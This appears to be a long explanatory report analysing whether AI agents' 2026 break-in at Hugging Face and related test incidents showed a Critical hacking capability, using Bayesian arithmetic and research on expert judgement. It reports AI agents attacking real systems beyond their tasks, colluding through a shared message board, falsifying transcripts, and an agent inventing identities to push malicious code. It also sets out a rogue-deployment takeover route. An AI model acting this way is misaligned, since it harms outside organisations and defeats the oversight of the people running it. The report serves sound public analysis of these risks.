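OpenAI ran so many agents that some were bound to get lucky. That matters little if the threshold is about whole campaigns rather than single runs. An assessor should worry more that Hugging Face may, by chance, have had leaked credentials and weak points that most well-defended companies would not.

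### Replays that would separate the causes

The best way to separate these explanations is to repeat the attack and change one thing at a time. That would require a closed copy of Hugging Face's systems as they stood on 10 July. The copy would have to include the leaked credentials, except in tests of how much they helped.

| Replay | What the testers change | What success would suggest | What failure would suggest |
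|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | One copy of the internal research model gets the group's whole computing budget and no message board | The group mainly saved time | The group's many attempts or shared finds were important |
| Older model | A model rated below High gets the same number of agents, budget and tools, but none of the earlier finds | The target or the set-up explains much of the result | The newer model's own ability explains more of it |
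| Fresh target | The internal research model attacks an unfamiliar, well-defended network with defenders on duty and no leaked credentials | Its ability extends beyond Hugging Face | Weak defences, luck or practice in training contributed |
| Human team | Skilled security testers get the same starting access and a fixed time limit | If they succeed quickly, the target was fairly easy | The target was hard, so the agents' success is more impressive |

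Testers would have to run each version several times, because one failure could be bad luck. They would also need OpenAI to unlock the internal research model. Because both companies have published detailed accounts of the attack, a newer model or a human team might already know how to get in. Using the fresh target avoids this last problem and comes closest to what the threshold describes, so OpenAI should choose that test if it can run only one.

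## How far can one event shift a well-reasoned estimate?

One verified break-in proves that such a break-in can happen. In a note on the summer's first two disclosures, by OpenAI and Anthropic, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two cases in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern" but do show that the risk is "no longer hypothetical".

The exploit condition in OpenAI's threshold requires "many" systems, and people who rely on a claim about what a model can do usually assume the model could do it again. Both are claims about how often the model succeeds, across targets or attempts, and a single success is compatible with almost any success rate.

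Suppose a model attacks once and succeeds. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of that result is also *p*. Statisticians conventionally reject any value of *p* that would produce a result this good less than 5 per cent of the time, which here rules out only values below 0.05. The one-sided 95 per cent lower bound is therefore 5 per cent, so the model's true success rate could be anywhere from 5 to 100 per cent.

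If all *n* independent tries succeed, the chance of that result is *p*ⁿ, and the lower bound is the value of *p* at which *p*ⁿ = 0.05. Ten successes in a row raise the bound to about 74 per cent, and 29 raise it above 90 per cent.

Even the 5 per cent figure holds only if there was just one attempt. If it is meant to cover other targets, this target must also have been picked at random, but the agents chose Hugging Face themselves.

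### Combining the event with what was known before

Bayes' rule shows how much an event should change an estimate. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the event = odds before the event × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the event if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here the claim is that the internal research model had crossed the Critical threshold.

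The numbers in this example are invented. Before the incident, an assessor thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the model is Critical, which gives odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. She thinks a break-in like the one at Hugging Face had a probability of 0.5 if the model had crossed the threshold and 0.1 if it had not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 5, so the odds rise to 1.25 and the probability to 1.25 ÷ 2.25, or about 56 per cent.

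She then learns that hundreds of agents pooled their discoveries and that the target's defences had gaps. A weaker model now seems more likely to have succeeded, so she raises the 0.1 to 0.4. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.25 and the final probability to about 24 per cent, only four points above her starting estimate. She might also raise the 0.5, since an easy target helps a strong attacker too. If she raises it to 0.8, the ratio is 2 and the final probability is about 33 per cent.

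The starting estimate matters too:

| Estimate before the event | After a ratio of 1.25 | After a ratio of 5 | After a ratio of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 21% | 80% |
| 20% | 24% | 56% | 95% |
| 50% | 56% | 83% | 99% |

The last column shows what near-certainty would require. A probability of 95 per cent means odds of 19, so the evidence must multiply the starting odds of 0.25 by 76. If the assessor keeps her 0.5, the break-in must have had a probability of less than about 1 in 150 for a model that had not crossed the threshold. Two people who agree on every fact about the attack can still reach very different conclusions because they disagree about that probability.

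### The attempts that failed

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands. Suppose each run independently had a 0.1 per cent chance of breaking in, which is again an invented figure. The chance that all 1,200 would fail is 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 30 per cent, so the chance that at least one would succeed is about 70 per cent. If the break-in was one success in 1,200 tries, the lower bound on the success rate per run falls from 5 per cent to about 0.004 per cent.

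This does not count against the model if the right unit is a whole campaign, as it arguably is for a threshold about catastrophe. But then the Hugging Face incident counts as one successful campaign, and the lower bound of 5 per cent applies to campaigns.

A large number of runs also makes it harder to tell a strong model from a weaker one. Suppose a Critical model would succeed in 1 per cent of runs and a lesser model in 0.1 per cent. A success in a single run would favour Critical by ten to one. Over 1,200 runs, the stronger model is almost certain to succeed at least once and the weaker one has a 70 per cent chance of doing so, which makes the likelihood ratio only about 1.4.

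An assessor could normally recover the lost information by counting successes, since the stronger model should have about 12 and the weaker one about 1, but that doesn't work here because the agents told one another what they had found. In OpenAI's account, one agent confirmed that a specially made dataset could make a Hugging Face server run a command, but did not run one. Soon afterwards, an agent used the same method to run a command.

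The 700 or so agents that joined the attack therefore shouldn't be counted as anything close to 700 separate successes. METR looked at the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that over 90 per cent of them quickly joined in. This high rate shows how readily the agents followed one another, but not how many of them could have found a way in alone.

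Sharing can also make the 70 per cent figure far too low. An attack might have two steps, each of which one agent in 100 would work out. A lone agent would then have a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing both, and the chance that at least one of 1,200 isolated agents does so would be about 11 per cent. If agents can build on each other's discoveries, one will almost certainly find the first step and another the second, so the group is almost certain to complete the attack.

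OpenAI reports one independent repeat, the two takeovers of the sandbox's virtual machine on 9 July. This is better evidence of skill than hundreds of linked successes, although it comes from OpenAI's own test environment and not an outside company.

### Which attempts become public

A break-in has a victim and may be disclosed, while a failed attempt often leaves only a log. On 8 May, for example, an agent tried and failed to make Artifactory fetch material from the internet for it. OpenAI mentioned this in August as background, because other agents had succeeded with the same type of attack by 26 May, but most failures are not followed by a success that gives anyone a reason to mention them.

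Some failed attempts do become public. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) includes a report by the evaluator Transluce of "apparently failed rudimentary hacking attempts" on Canada's national library and archive. The attempts took place in May and June, but Transluce did not report them to the Canadian government until 28 September. Transluce could not confidently link them to OpenAI, though they resembled earlier activity by the company's agents.

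Successes can also stay hidden. India's cybersecurity agency said in October that AI models under test had broken into Indian organisations and read confidential records. According to Geo News' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, says govt* (2026), none of the organisations had noticed, and the AI company had raised the alarm in every case. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached outside systems in January 2026, and that the company discovered this only in August, through a huge search.

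Missing failures make models look more reliable than they are. Missing successes make break-ins look rarer than they are, but this is probably a smaller problem for the threshold question. The hidden successes that developers have described in detail involved weak passwords and similar openings, so a few more like them would add little to the case that any model is Critical.

### A count that includes the quiet runs

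The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives a fuller count, covering 122 runs of a hacking challenge that tested seven models on two simulated networks. AISI gave the agents open internet access, mainly so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In late July 2026, agents in ten of the runs took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, and AISI counted 19 such actions.

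In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

AISI noticed the problem because data was leaving its systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It then checked all 122 runs, with automated scans and by hand. Without that check, a reader who heard about the fake identities could not know whether agents did such things in one run in two or one in a thousand.

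| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The difference between Mythos 5 and the other models looks large, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, the site that hosted the project, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left accounts and instructions, which later agents found and used. AISI says the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent. The 21 per cent figure therefore describes those 43 runs fairly but is an unreliable estimate of the rate in future runs.

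These rates also measure propensity, because AISI counted agents' unauthorised actions whether or not they succeeded. The most serious attempts failed. To estimate capability, AISI would have to count successes among serious attempts on well-defended targets.

The set-up affected the rates too. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its task. In others, it misbehaved despite having what it needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agent understood that its actions were real. Anthropic's later review, as summarised by Associated Press, also described what the model tends to do, finding it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began", even after telling the model that it was dealing with real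 developers.

#### Choosing the denominator

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of a much larger sample, 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Claude broke into the real systems of an outside organisation in six of them, or about 1 run in 23,500, compared with 1 in 12 at AISI.

Mythos 5 took part in both sets of tests, so differences between developers' models cannot explain much of the gap. AISI ran one hard challenge repeatedly and counted attempts, while Anthropic searched a much wider set of tests and counted only break-ins. Anthropic's rate would presumably be higher if it covered only runs of the scenarios that went wrong. Someone could make AI agents look safe by quoting Anthropic's figure, or dangerous by quoting AISI's, without saying anything false.

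### Were the other breaches independent repeats?

Independent repeats would greatly strengthen the experts' case. Three independent events, each with the invented likelihood ratio of 5, would have a combined ratio of 125, more than the 76 needed to go from 20 to 95 per cent. By late September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all admitted that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. Adding these to the Hugging Face incident would bring the count to four developers, but the ratios can be multiplied this way only if the incidents are independent.

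Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July:

- **A company's website.** In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of a fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data.
- **A malicious package.** Mythos 5 uploaded a booby-trapped package to PyPI, the public library of Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude then used to go further.
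- **A wide search.** An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application by well-known methods. It stopped when it realised that the target was real.

In each case the prompt described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access. That description was false because of a misunderstanding with the contractor that ran the tests, so Claude didn't have to escape from anything.

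Meta disclosed its case on 5 August. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes it to a configuration error, as in Anthropic's case. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had reached the internet through an unknown flaw. Google's case was the last to become public. According to a news report quoted by Willison, Gemini hacked three companies in May.

All these tests involved the same contractor, Irregular. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that OpenAI also disclosed a case from Irregular's tests, separate from the Hugging Face one. According to Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Irregular says it told all four developers in late July, but they made their announcements separately over the next seven weeks. To the public, this looked like a series of new events. On 7 August,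 Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular would not say whether any other clients had the same problem.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the later disclosures were "not materially separate incidents" and that the issue came from a single test scenario, in which a model had to help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular had invented the company's name without noticing that it matched a real web address, and in a few runs models attacked the real site.

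That explanation fits Anthropic's first incident but not the other two, since Anthropic says each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. All three had the unintended internet connection in common. Irregular has an obvious interest in counting several embarrassments as one, and its clients may not mind if the contractor takes the blame. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, but Bloomberg noted that he had given few technical details.

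Whether an assessor counts related disclosures as separate events can change her estimate substantially. Suppose each of four disclosures deserved a likelihood ratio of 2, and she starts at 20 per cent. If she treats them as independent, the ratios multiply to 16 and her estimate rises to 80 per cent. If she treats them as one event, it rises to 33 per cent. The right figure for these cases is probably in between, because different companies trained the models, but one contractor's mistake gave the models their opportunity and gave several of them the same target.

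Even the generous count, however, is little help in judging whether a model has reached the Critical threshold. Irregular says the website lacked several common security practices and that most frontier models found it easy to exploit. Anthropic says Claude used basic techniques and found no complex flaws. A model well below Critical could have done the same, so the likelihood ratio for each case is close to 1, and multiplying these ratios together still gives about 1. These breaches do show that several developers' models will attack real systems that they mistake for part of a test. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were more impressive because they discovered new flaws and exploited them.

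### Could one unprecedented event be decisive?

An opponent can accept this arithmetic and still reject the numbers used in it. Before July, no AI agents were known to have broken into a company by themselves through flaws they had discovered. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", and people had used weaker models on an enormous scale without any known case like it. On this view, the chance that a model below Critical would do such a thing is far less than 1 in 150. One case is then enough to show that the model has reached Critical, just as catching one living coelacanth in 1938 was enough to show that the fish was not extinct.

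This reasoning is valid, and it works for some claims about the incident. A single serious escape is strong evidence against the claim that a developer can contain its agents, because such an escape should almost never happen if that claim is true. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told CBS News that the hack was "clear evidence" that nobody knows how to build such agents safely. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, called it "a great warning shot" for losing control of more capable models. But neither was talking about the Critical threshold.

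The lack of precedent is weaker evidence that the model crossed the threshold than it may seem. If *n* comparable campaigns by models below Critical had all failed, the 95 per cent upper bound on their success rate would be about 3 ÷ *n*, so a bound of 1 in 150 would require about 450 failed campaigns. Ordinary use does not count as a comparable campaign because it rarely combines missing filters, very long runs and hundreds of agents that share what they find. Probably no one had run 450 such campaigns before July. Earlier models may have been able to do the same but lacked the opportunity.

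Earlier tests also make it hard to believe that a weaker model had almost no chance. Epoch AI pointed to ExploitBench, a test of attacks on web browsers, where Anthropic's Mythos once built an exploit more reliable than the best human attempts. AISI had also seen a small precursor to July's events, when a model accidentally given an impossible hacking task tried to get into the test's own infrastructure. Epoch AI gave no probability, and it wrote the day after OpenAI's admission, so hindsight may have made the attack seem more predictable than it was. The test results, however, came before the incident.

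Those results may suggest that models were already close to Critical, but then the assessor should have started with a higher estimate. If the earlier tests raise her starting point from 20 to 50 per cent and lower the likelihood ratio from 5 to 1.25, she still finishes at 56 per cent. In that case, most of the evidence was available before the attack on Hugging Face, which added six percentage points.

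The coelacanth comparison fails because a species is either extinct or not, whereas a model can fall just short of Critical. A model just below the threshold might break into Hugging Face about as easily as one just above it. OpenAI rated even GPT-5.6 Sol only High, so a model that is "not Critical" could still be very capable. Suppose a model that is not Critical is equally likely to be near the threshold, with a 30 per cent chance of managing the attack, or far below it, with almost no chance. The overall chance is then about 15 per cent. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.3 and raises the assessor's estimate from 20 to 45 per cent, which is a large change but well short of proof.

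The opponent has a better argument under the attack condition. If Hugging Face was a hardened target and the strategy was novel, a model without the ability almost certainly could not have carried out the attack. One success would be close to decisive evidence of the ability, unless "can" means "can do reliably". But calculating the model's success rate won't show whether Hugging Face was hardened.

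## What does expert judgement add to the public facts?

An expert's opinion could help settle whether Hugging Face was a hardened target and whether the attack on it was novel. But few experts on AI policy are also experts at breaking into servers.

### What an expert would need to know

The claim that a model reached Critical calls for four kinds of expertise, and each depends on different evidence.

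| Expertise | What it helps to judge | What the expert has to see |
|---|---|---|
| Reading policy text | Whether the threshold's wording covers the reported facts | The policy, its earlier versions and OpenAI's past use of it |
| Exploit development | How hard the new flaws were to find, and how serious they were | The flaws themselves, or a detailed technical description |
| Incident forensics | What the agents did, in what order, and whether anyone helped them | Server logs and the agents' transcripts |
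| Model evaluation | Whether the model could do the same elsewhere | A working copy of the model and suitable targets |

On 25 July, outsiders had only the evidence in the first row. That evidence suited the expertise of Nathan Calvin, Tyler Johnston and Peter Wildeford, who all work on law, policy or corporate accountability.

Johnston knew the policy well enough to make one argument that a security specialist would probably have missed. In February, OpenAI had defended itself against his group by saying that certain safeguards were required only for a model that also had long-range autonomy. In July he told Nolan that the model behind the hack "clearly has long-range autonomy", and asked where those safeguards were. This argument relies only on the policy, OpenAI's earlier reply and the report that the agents had worked alone for days. But it concerns what OpenAI had to do at the High level,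 and does not help to show that the model was Critical.

Experts without inside access could also add technical knowledge. On 23 July, Willison (2026) quoted the technologist Martin Alderson, who pointed out that Hugging Face has "an enormous attack surface". It runs models and code that strangers upload, so an attacker has more places to try than at most companies. Alderson also said that Hugging Face had invested in its defences. His remark about the attack surface is a reason to be careful with the word "hardened", though he had not inspected the company's security.

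Marius Hobbhahn, whose company tests models, had the most relevant background in model evaluation among the people quoted that week. He could not test this model, and he talked about containment rather than the threshold.

### When experience deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman studied how intuitive judgement goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions were often right. They expected to disagree when they compared their views in 2009, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* they agreed on most points. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust if the field is regular enough for the available signs to be informative, and if the expert has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those signs. The second condition depends on the first because, as Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making*, experience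 gives accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

Some nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. They could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, although at first they could not explain how. People who forecast distant political events don't meet the conditions, however experienced they are.

Exploit developers are in a fairly similar position to the nurses. They can run an exploit and see whether it works, so someone who has written hundreds should have learned a lot about which flaws are hard to find. Their opinion of the two new flaws in Hugging Face's dataset software would deserve considerable weight.

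Nobody had comparable practice in deciding whether a model was Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI had never given a model that rating, so there were no past decisions to learn from. Lawyers normally learn from rulings which readings of a text courts accept, but OpenAI interprets its own policy and had not explained what it meant by "hardened".

Kahneman and Klein call this unevenness "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule among professionals. Auditors, for example, may be very good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Similarly, a security specialist might assess a flaw accurately and still be a poor judge of what the model would do to another company. Both the specialist and the people listening may find it hard to see where the specialist's skill ends.

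A confident tone doesn't show that a judgement is sound, because people often feel confident when a story fits together well, even if the evidence is poor. Kahneman and Klein warn that evidence which is "both redundant and flimsy" tends to make people overconfident. The story available in July fitted together very well, but it came mostly from two short company statements.

Experts are better at noticing that a situation is new to them than at predicting how it will turn out. Kahneman and Klein count noticing this as a mark of real expertise. They give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose heat shielding has unexpected damage, a situation the firefighters have had no chance to learn. An experienced commander might see at once that the fire was unusual but be unable to say when the building would fall. The widespread alarm among specialists in July is therefore better evidence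 that the incident was new than that it belonged at a particular level of OpenAI's scale.

These conditions apply to intuitions, and they matter less when an expert gives reasons that other people can check. For example, the strength of Johnston's argument about long-range autonomy depends on how strong its premises are, regardless of who makes it.

A scoring rule could not have replaced the experts, because it needs many similar past cases and a reliable record of the right answers, and OpenAI had neither for Critical models. In other fields, formulas have often matched or outperformed professionals. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared the two. Formulas did better in 63 studies, professionals did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference.

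### How knowing the outcome distorts judgement

Everyone who commented in July already knew that the attack had succeeded. People who know how something ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call *hindsight bias*.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in an experiment published in 1975. He gave people a short account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been, given that account. People who did not know the result gave a British victory an average probability of about 34 per cent, while those told that the British had won gave it about 57 per cent. People told that one of the other outcomes had happened also gave that outcome a higher probability.

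In the Hugging Face case, hindsight bias could make the incident seem less informative than it was. The invented probabilities of a break-in used earlier, 0.5 for a Critical model and 0.1 for a weaker one, gave a likelihood ratio of 5. If hindsight adds 0.2 to each, the ratio falls to about 2.3 (0.7/0.3). Someone who says in late July that any good model could have broken in may be making this mistake.

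*Outcome bias* can push the other way. It is the tendency to judge a decision or performance by its result, even when luck or other people's mistakes contributed to it. If Hugging Face had cut the agents off on the first afternoon, few people would have called the model Critical, even though the agents would have found the same two flaws in Hugging Face's software. An assessor can partly correct for this by asking which of her conclusions would still hold if the attack had failed at the last step.

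A panel can also question a conclusion that seems obvious by using Klein's *premortem*, in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and each member spends two minutes writing down why. A panel about to call the model Critical could imagine that later tests had put it well below the threshold, then write down what it had overlooked. It should do the same exercise before deciding that the model was only High.

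### How to question experts more carefully

A reporter who asks three people for their opinions has no good way to tell which to trust most. *Structured elicitation* is a set of methods for getting estimates from experts under fixed rules, and some of these methods also test the experts.

The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed one of the best known, the *classical model*. It works like this:

1. The organisers write calibration questions, whose answers they know and the experts do not.
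2. Each expert gives three figures for every question: a low one that has a 5 per cent chance of being above the truth, a middle one, and a high one that has a 5 per cent chance of being below it.
3. The organisers score how often the truth falls in each part of the expert's range, compared with how often it should, and how narrow the ranges are.
4. They multiply the two scores to get a weight for each expert, and can give no weight to someone whose ranges are badly off.
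5. The experts answer the real questions in the same form, and the organisers combine the answers using those weights.

With 20 calibration questions, the truth should fall outside an expert's range about twice. If it falls outside nine times, the expert is badly overconfident, and their answers get little or no weight, however distinguished they are. To test judgement about hacking ability, the organisers might ask how many of a set of private test networks a given model had broken into. They would still have to assume that experts who did well on those questions would also do well on the real one, and fractionated expertise is a reason to doubt this.

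The *Delphi method* relies more on revision. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists its principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. Each expert first makes an estimate alone. The organisers then circulate the estimates and reasons without names, and the experts revise their estimates. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or forceful person to sway the others.

#### Two trials on AI and hacking

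Researchers had tried a modified Delphi method on AI cyber risk before the Hugging Face incident. In this version, the experts discuss their first estimates, mainly to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence. They do not have to reach a consensus, and the organisers combine the final estimates mathematically.

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, ran a two-hour online pilot. They told experts that a criminal group had a 25 per cent chance of succeeding in creating malware without an AI model, and asked for the probability with a model's help. They described the model's ability by the hardest puzzle it could solve from Cybench, a hacking benchmark. They used five puzzles, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve.

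The researchers invited 20 experts. Seven answered every question, and the researchers excluded two experts' answers because those experts had misread what was asked. The remaining estimates of the group's chance of success were 30 to 35 per cent with the models of the time, and 40 to 65 per cent with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles.

That wide range came largely from a split between two groups that held separate discussions. On the fourth puzzle, three experts in the first group gave final estimates of 55 to 60 per cent, while two in the second gave 33 per cent. The first group thought an AI able to solve such puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The second group thought real malware work was too messy for a puzzle to reveal much. Someone who saw only the second group's answers would have thought the experts agreed.

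The participants also asked what level of defence they should assume, and whether the AI could solve a puzzle once or consistently. The words "hardened" and "can" in OpenAI's threshold leave almost the same questions open. Experts who answer them differently without saying so will give different verdicts even if they agree about the model.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried a longer version in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts worked on a single scenario, a ransomware attack on a smaller company, in two rounds with a discussion in between. The full model required up to 50 estimates from each person, each with a best guess, a range and a reason, but the organisers trimmed the list because the process takes weeks or months.

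The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable, and a question about Critical would concern an AI at the more capable end. The researchers checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as people aware of their own uncertainty might. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another, and the average was 0.38. One participant apparently ignored the starting figure and gave an estimate three times lower, which would mean that AI made the attackers weaker.

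The report advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. Its nine experts were a convenience sample, and an estimate close to the group's average could still be wrong, because the whole group could be wrong. Both studies asked how much AI would help human criminals, but OpenAI's threshold concerns what a model can do by itself, so the studies' numbers don't apply to the Hugging Face case.

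The method would transfer better to specific questions that have answers, at least in principle. A panel could estimate how long a skilled human team would have needed to break into Hugging Face, or how many of ten named companies the model would get into. If the experts gave reasons for their estimates, readers could tell whether they disagreed about the model or about what "hardened" means.

### Three experts who read the same statement

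In the longer study, Murray and colleagues also questioned five simulated experts, which they created by giving one AI model descriptions of five fictional specialists. The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the human experts did, but the researchers could not tell whether this reflected genuine agreement or a lack of variety. Agreement among human experts is similarly hard to interpret when they all rely on the same source.

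Averaging several opinions cancels mistakes that only one person makes. It does not cancel mistakes that everyone shares. If *n* experts are equally reliable and the correlation between any two experts' errors is *r*, the number of fully independent experts who would be worth as much is

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each expert's error has variance *v*, the average of *n* correlated opinions has variance *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*, while the average of *m* independent ones has variance *v* / *m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number.

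For three experts with a correlation of 0.8, it is 3 ÷ 2.6, or about 1.15. The second and third experts together add about as much as 15 per cent of one independent expert. Recruiting more people scarcely helps:

| Correlation between errors | 3 experts | 10 experts | 100 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 3.57 | 4.81 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.82 | 1.98 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.25 |

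Nobody has measured the correlation among the July experts' judgements, and it probably differed between parts of the claim. Each expert could read OpenAI's policy directly, so their agreement about its wording is some evidence that they read it correctly. But all three relied on the two companies' disclosures for what the agents had done, so an error in those disclosures would have misled all of them.

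One error spread this way. OpenAI's first statement said that the agents had wanted the test solutions, and that became the accepted explanation until METR's report complicated it. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* describes this as "an error that I had been making ever since the initial attack". Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, had started with the same belief. Cotra and Platformer's columnist agreed only because they had learned it from the same source.

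Repetition can also make one opinion look like several. Fortune reported on 25 July that the models "may have" crossed the line. A few days later, Platformer wrote that experts had "noted" that the incident signalled a Critical capability. A reader of both articles might think that the claim had gained support, when the second article had only stated it less cautiously.

### What Ajeya Cotra concluded after seeing the transcripts

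Cotra's judgement is worth comparing with the July statements because she had far better evidence. After the investigation, she published an essay about what had surprised her, in her own name rather than METR's.

She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one had created some helpers. She had suspected that reports of agents "leaving notes" were garbled, and she was wrong about the motive. She was also surprised that the agents were willing to take risks for one another and that they tried to falsify their own transcripts.

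Cotra had followed AI risk closely for years and still misunderstood the incident until she saw the transcripts. This suggests that in July even a very well-informed outsider could not have filled the gaps in the companies' statements through expertise alone. She had been wrong about the number of agents, and most of her other mistakes were about their goals and behaviour.

Platformer quoted Cotra's conclusion that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In the route she had in mind, agents would first set up a *rogue deployment*, meaning copies of themselves that keep running inside an AI company without permission. They would then weaken the systems meant to detect them and draw newer models into the group. The agents could gain control of the company as it handed over more of its work to AI. Cotra expected agents to be capable of the first step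 within six months, which is a much more limited forecast than a takeover in that time.

She had read how the agents reasoned, so she was well placed to say that they were more ambitious and cooperative than those in earlier publicly known cases of cheating. The 50 per cent figure is much harder to assess, even with the transcripts, because no one has seen an AI takeover or had feedback on what halfway to one looks like. Her phrase "feels like" also presents the figure as an impression.

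Cotra's conclusion also doesn't answer the question Fortune had raised. She was worried by the scale of the agents' cooperation, their ambition and their deceptiveness, which she described as matters of propensity. Agents could be alarming in all those ways while using fairly ordinary exploits. Her essay is strong evidence that OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but deciding whether the model was Critical would take the kind of hands-on expert testing that Astra later received.

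### What the July experts could establish

The public facts were enough for the experts to show that the threshold was ambiguous. Johnston's doubt about "all severity levels" showed this by itself. Anyone can check that doubt against the text, so it does not matter how many experts agreed or where they got their information.

They could also show that OpenAI owed the public an explanation. Wildeford's demand to hear "how this threshold works" was fair, because OpenAI's description of the attack came close to the definition of a level at which it had promised to halt development. OpenAI could fairly answer that it needed time to investigate and that some technical details would help attackers, but it could have said what it meant by "hardened" without describing any exploits.

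The same facts justified a formal assessment, which requires much less evidence than a Critical rating. A nurse's worry about an infant is a good reason to order a blood test, though it is not a diagnosis. OpenAI accepted within days that its Safety Advisory Group should consider the incident.

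## What evidence supported the first Critical designation?

OpenAI based its first Critical designation on tests that it mostly designed and ran itself. The tests covered Astra, which took no part in the Hugging Face incident, so they are not evidence about the internal research model. They show how OpenAI applies a threshold whose main terms it has not defined.

### From "cannot rule out" to a designation

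On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests. It then paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, OpenAI also told the White House that it would delay the release.

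At that point, OpenAI said only that it could no longer show that Astra was below the threshold. Some reporters presented this as a finding that Astra had crossed it. ITPro wrote in the headline of *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model* that the model had "passed a 'critical threshold'". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had "determined" that Astra presented a Critical risk. In its post that day, OpenAI still called the evidence "preliminary" and wrote that Astra "may meet" the threshold.

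OpenAI made the formal designation on 1 September, writing that it had run more tests and now believed Astra met the threshold. It released the model two days later with a system card, a document that describes a model's tests and safeguards.

### The benchmark results

OpenAI's most striking figure was a perfect score on ExploitBench. Epoch AI describes this as a test built by Carnegie Mellon University researchers from 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code in web pages. V8's developers have fixed all 41 flaws.

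OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a model receives the source code, a short description of each flaw and the fix, and has to turn the flaw into a working attack. It gets five attempts at each flaw. One complete success earns full marks, and intermediate steps can earn partial credit. Astra scored 100 per cent even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5 per cent. Earlier models had done much worse on the test. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded completely on 21 of the 41 flaws, with occasional human hints, and GPT-5.5 on two.

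However, OpenAI worried about *contamination*, which means that a model has seen test material during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that one to complete the task. Astra still had to build a working attack, but the result was poor evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar flaw.

OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives success rates of 39.0 per cent for Astra and 5.5 per cent for Sol. A footnote adds that a step limit had held Sol back, and that Sol reached 11.5 per cent when it hit fewer limits. On that fairer comparison, Astra's success rate was a little over three times Sol's, rather than seven.

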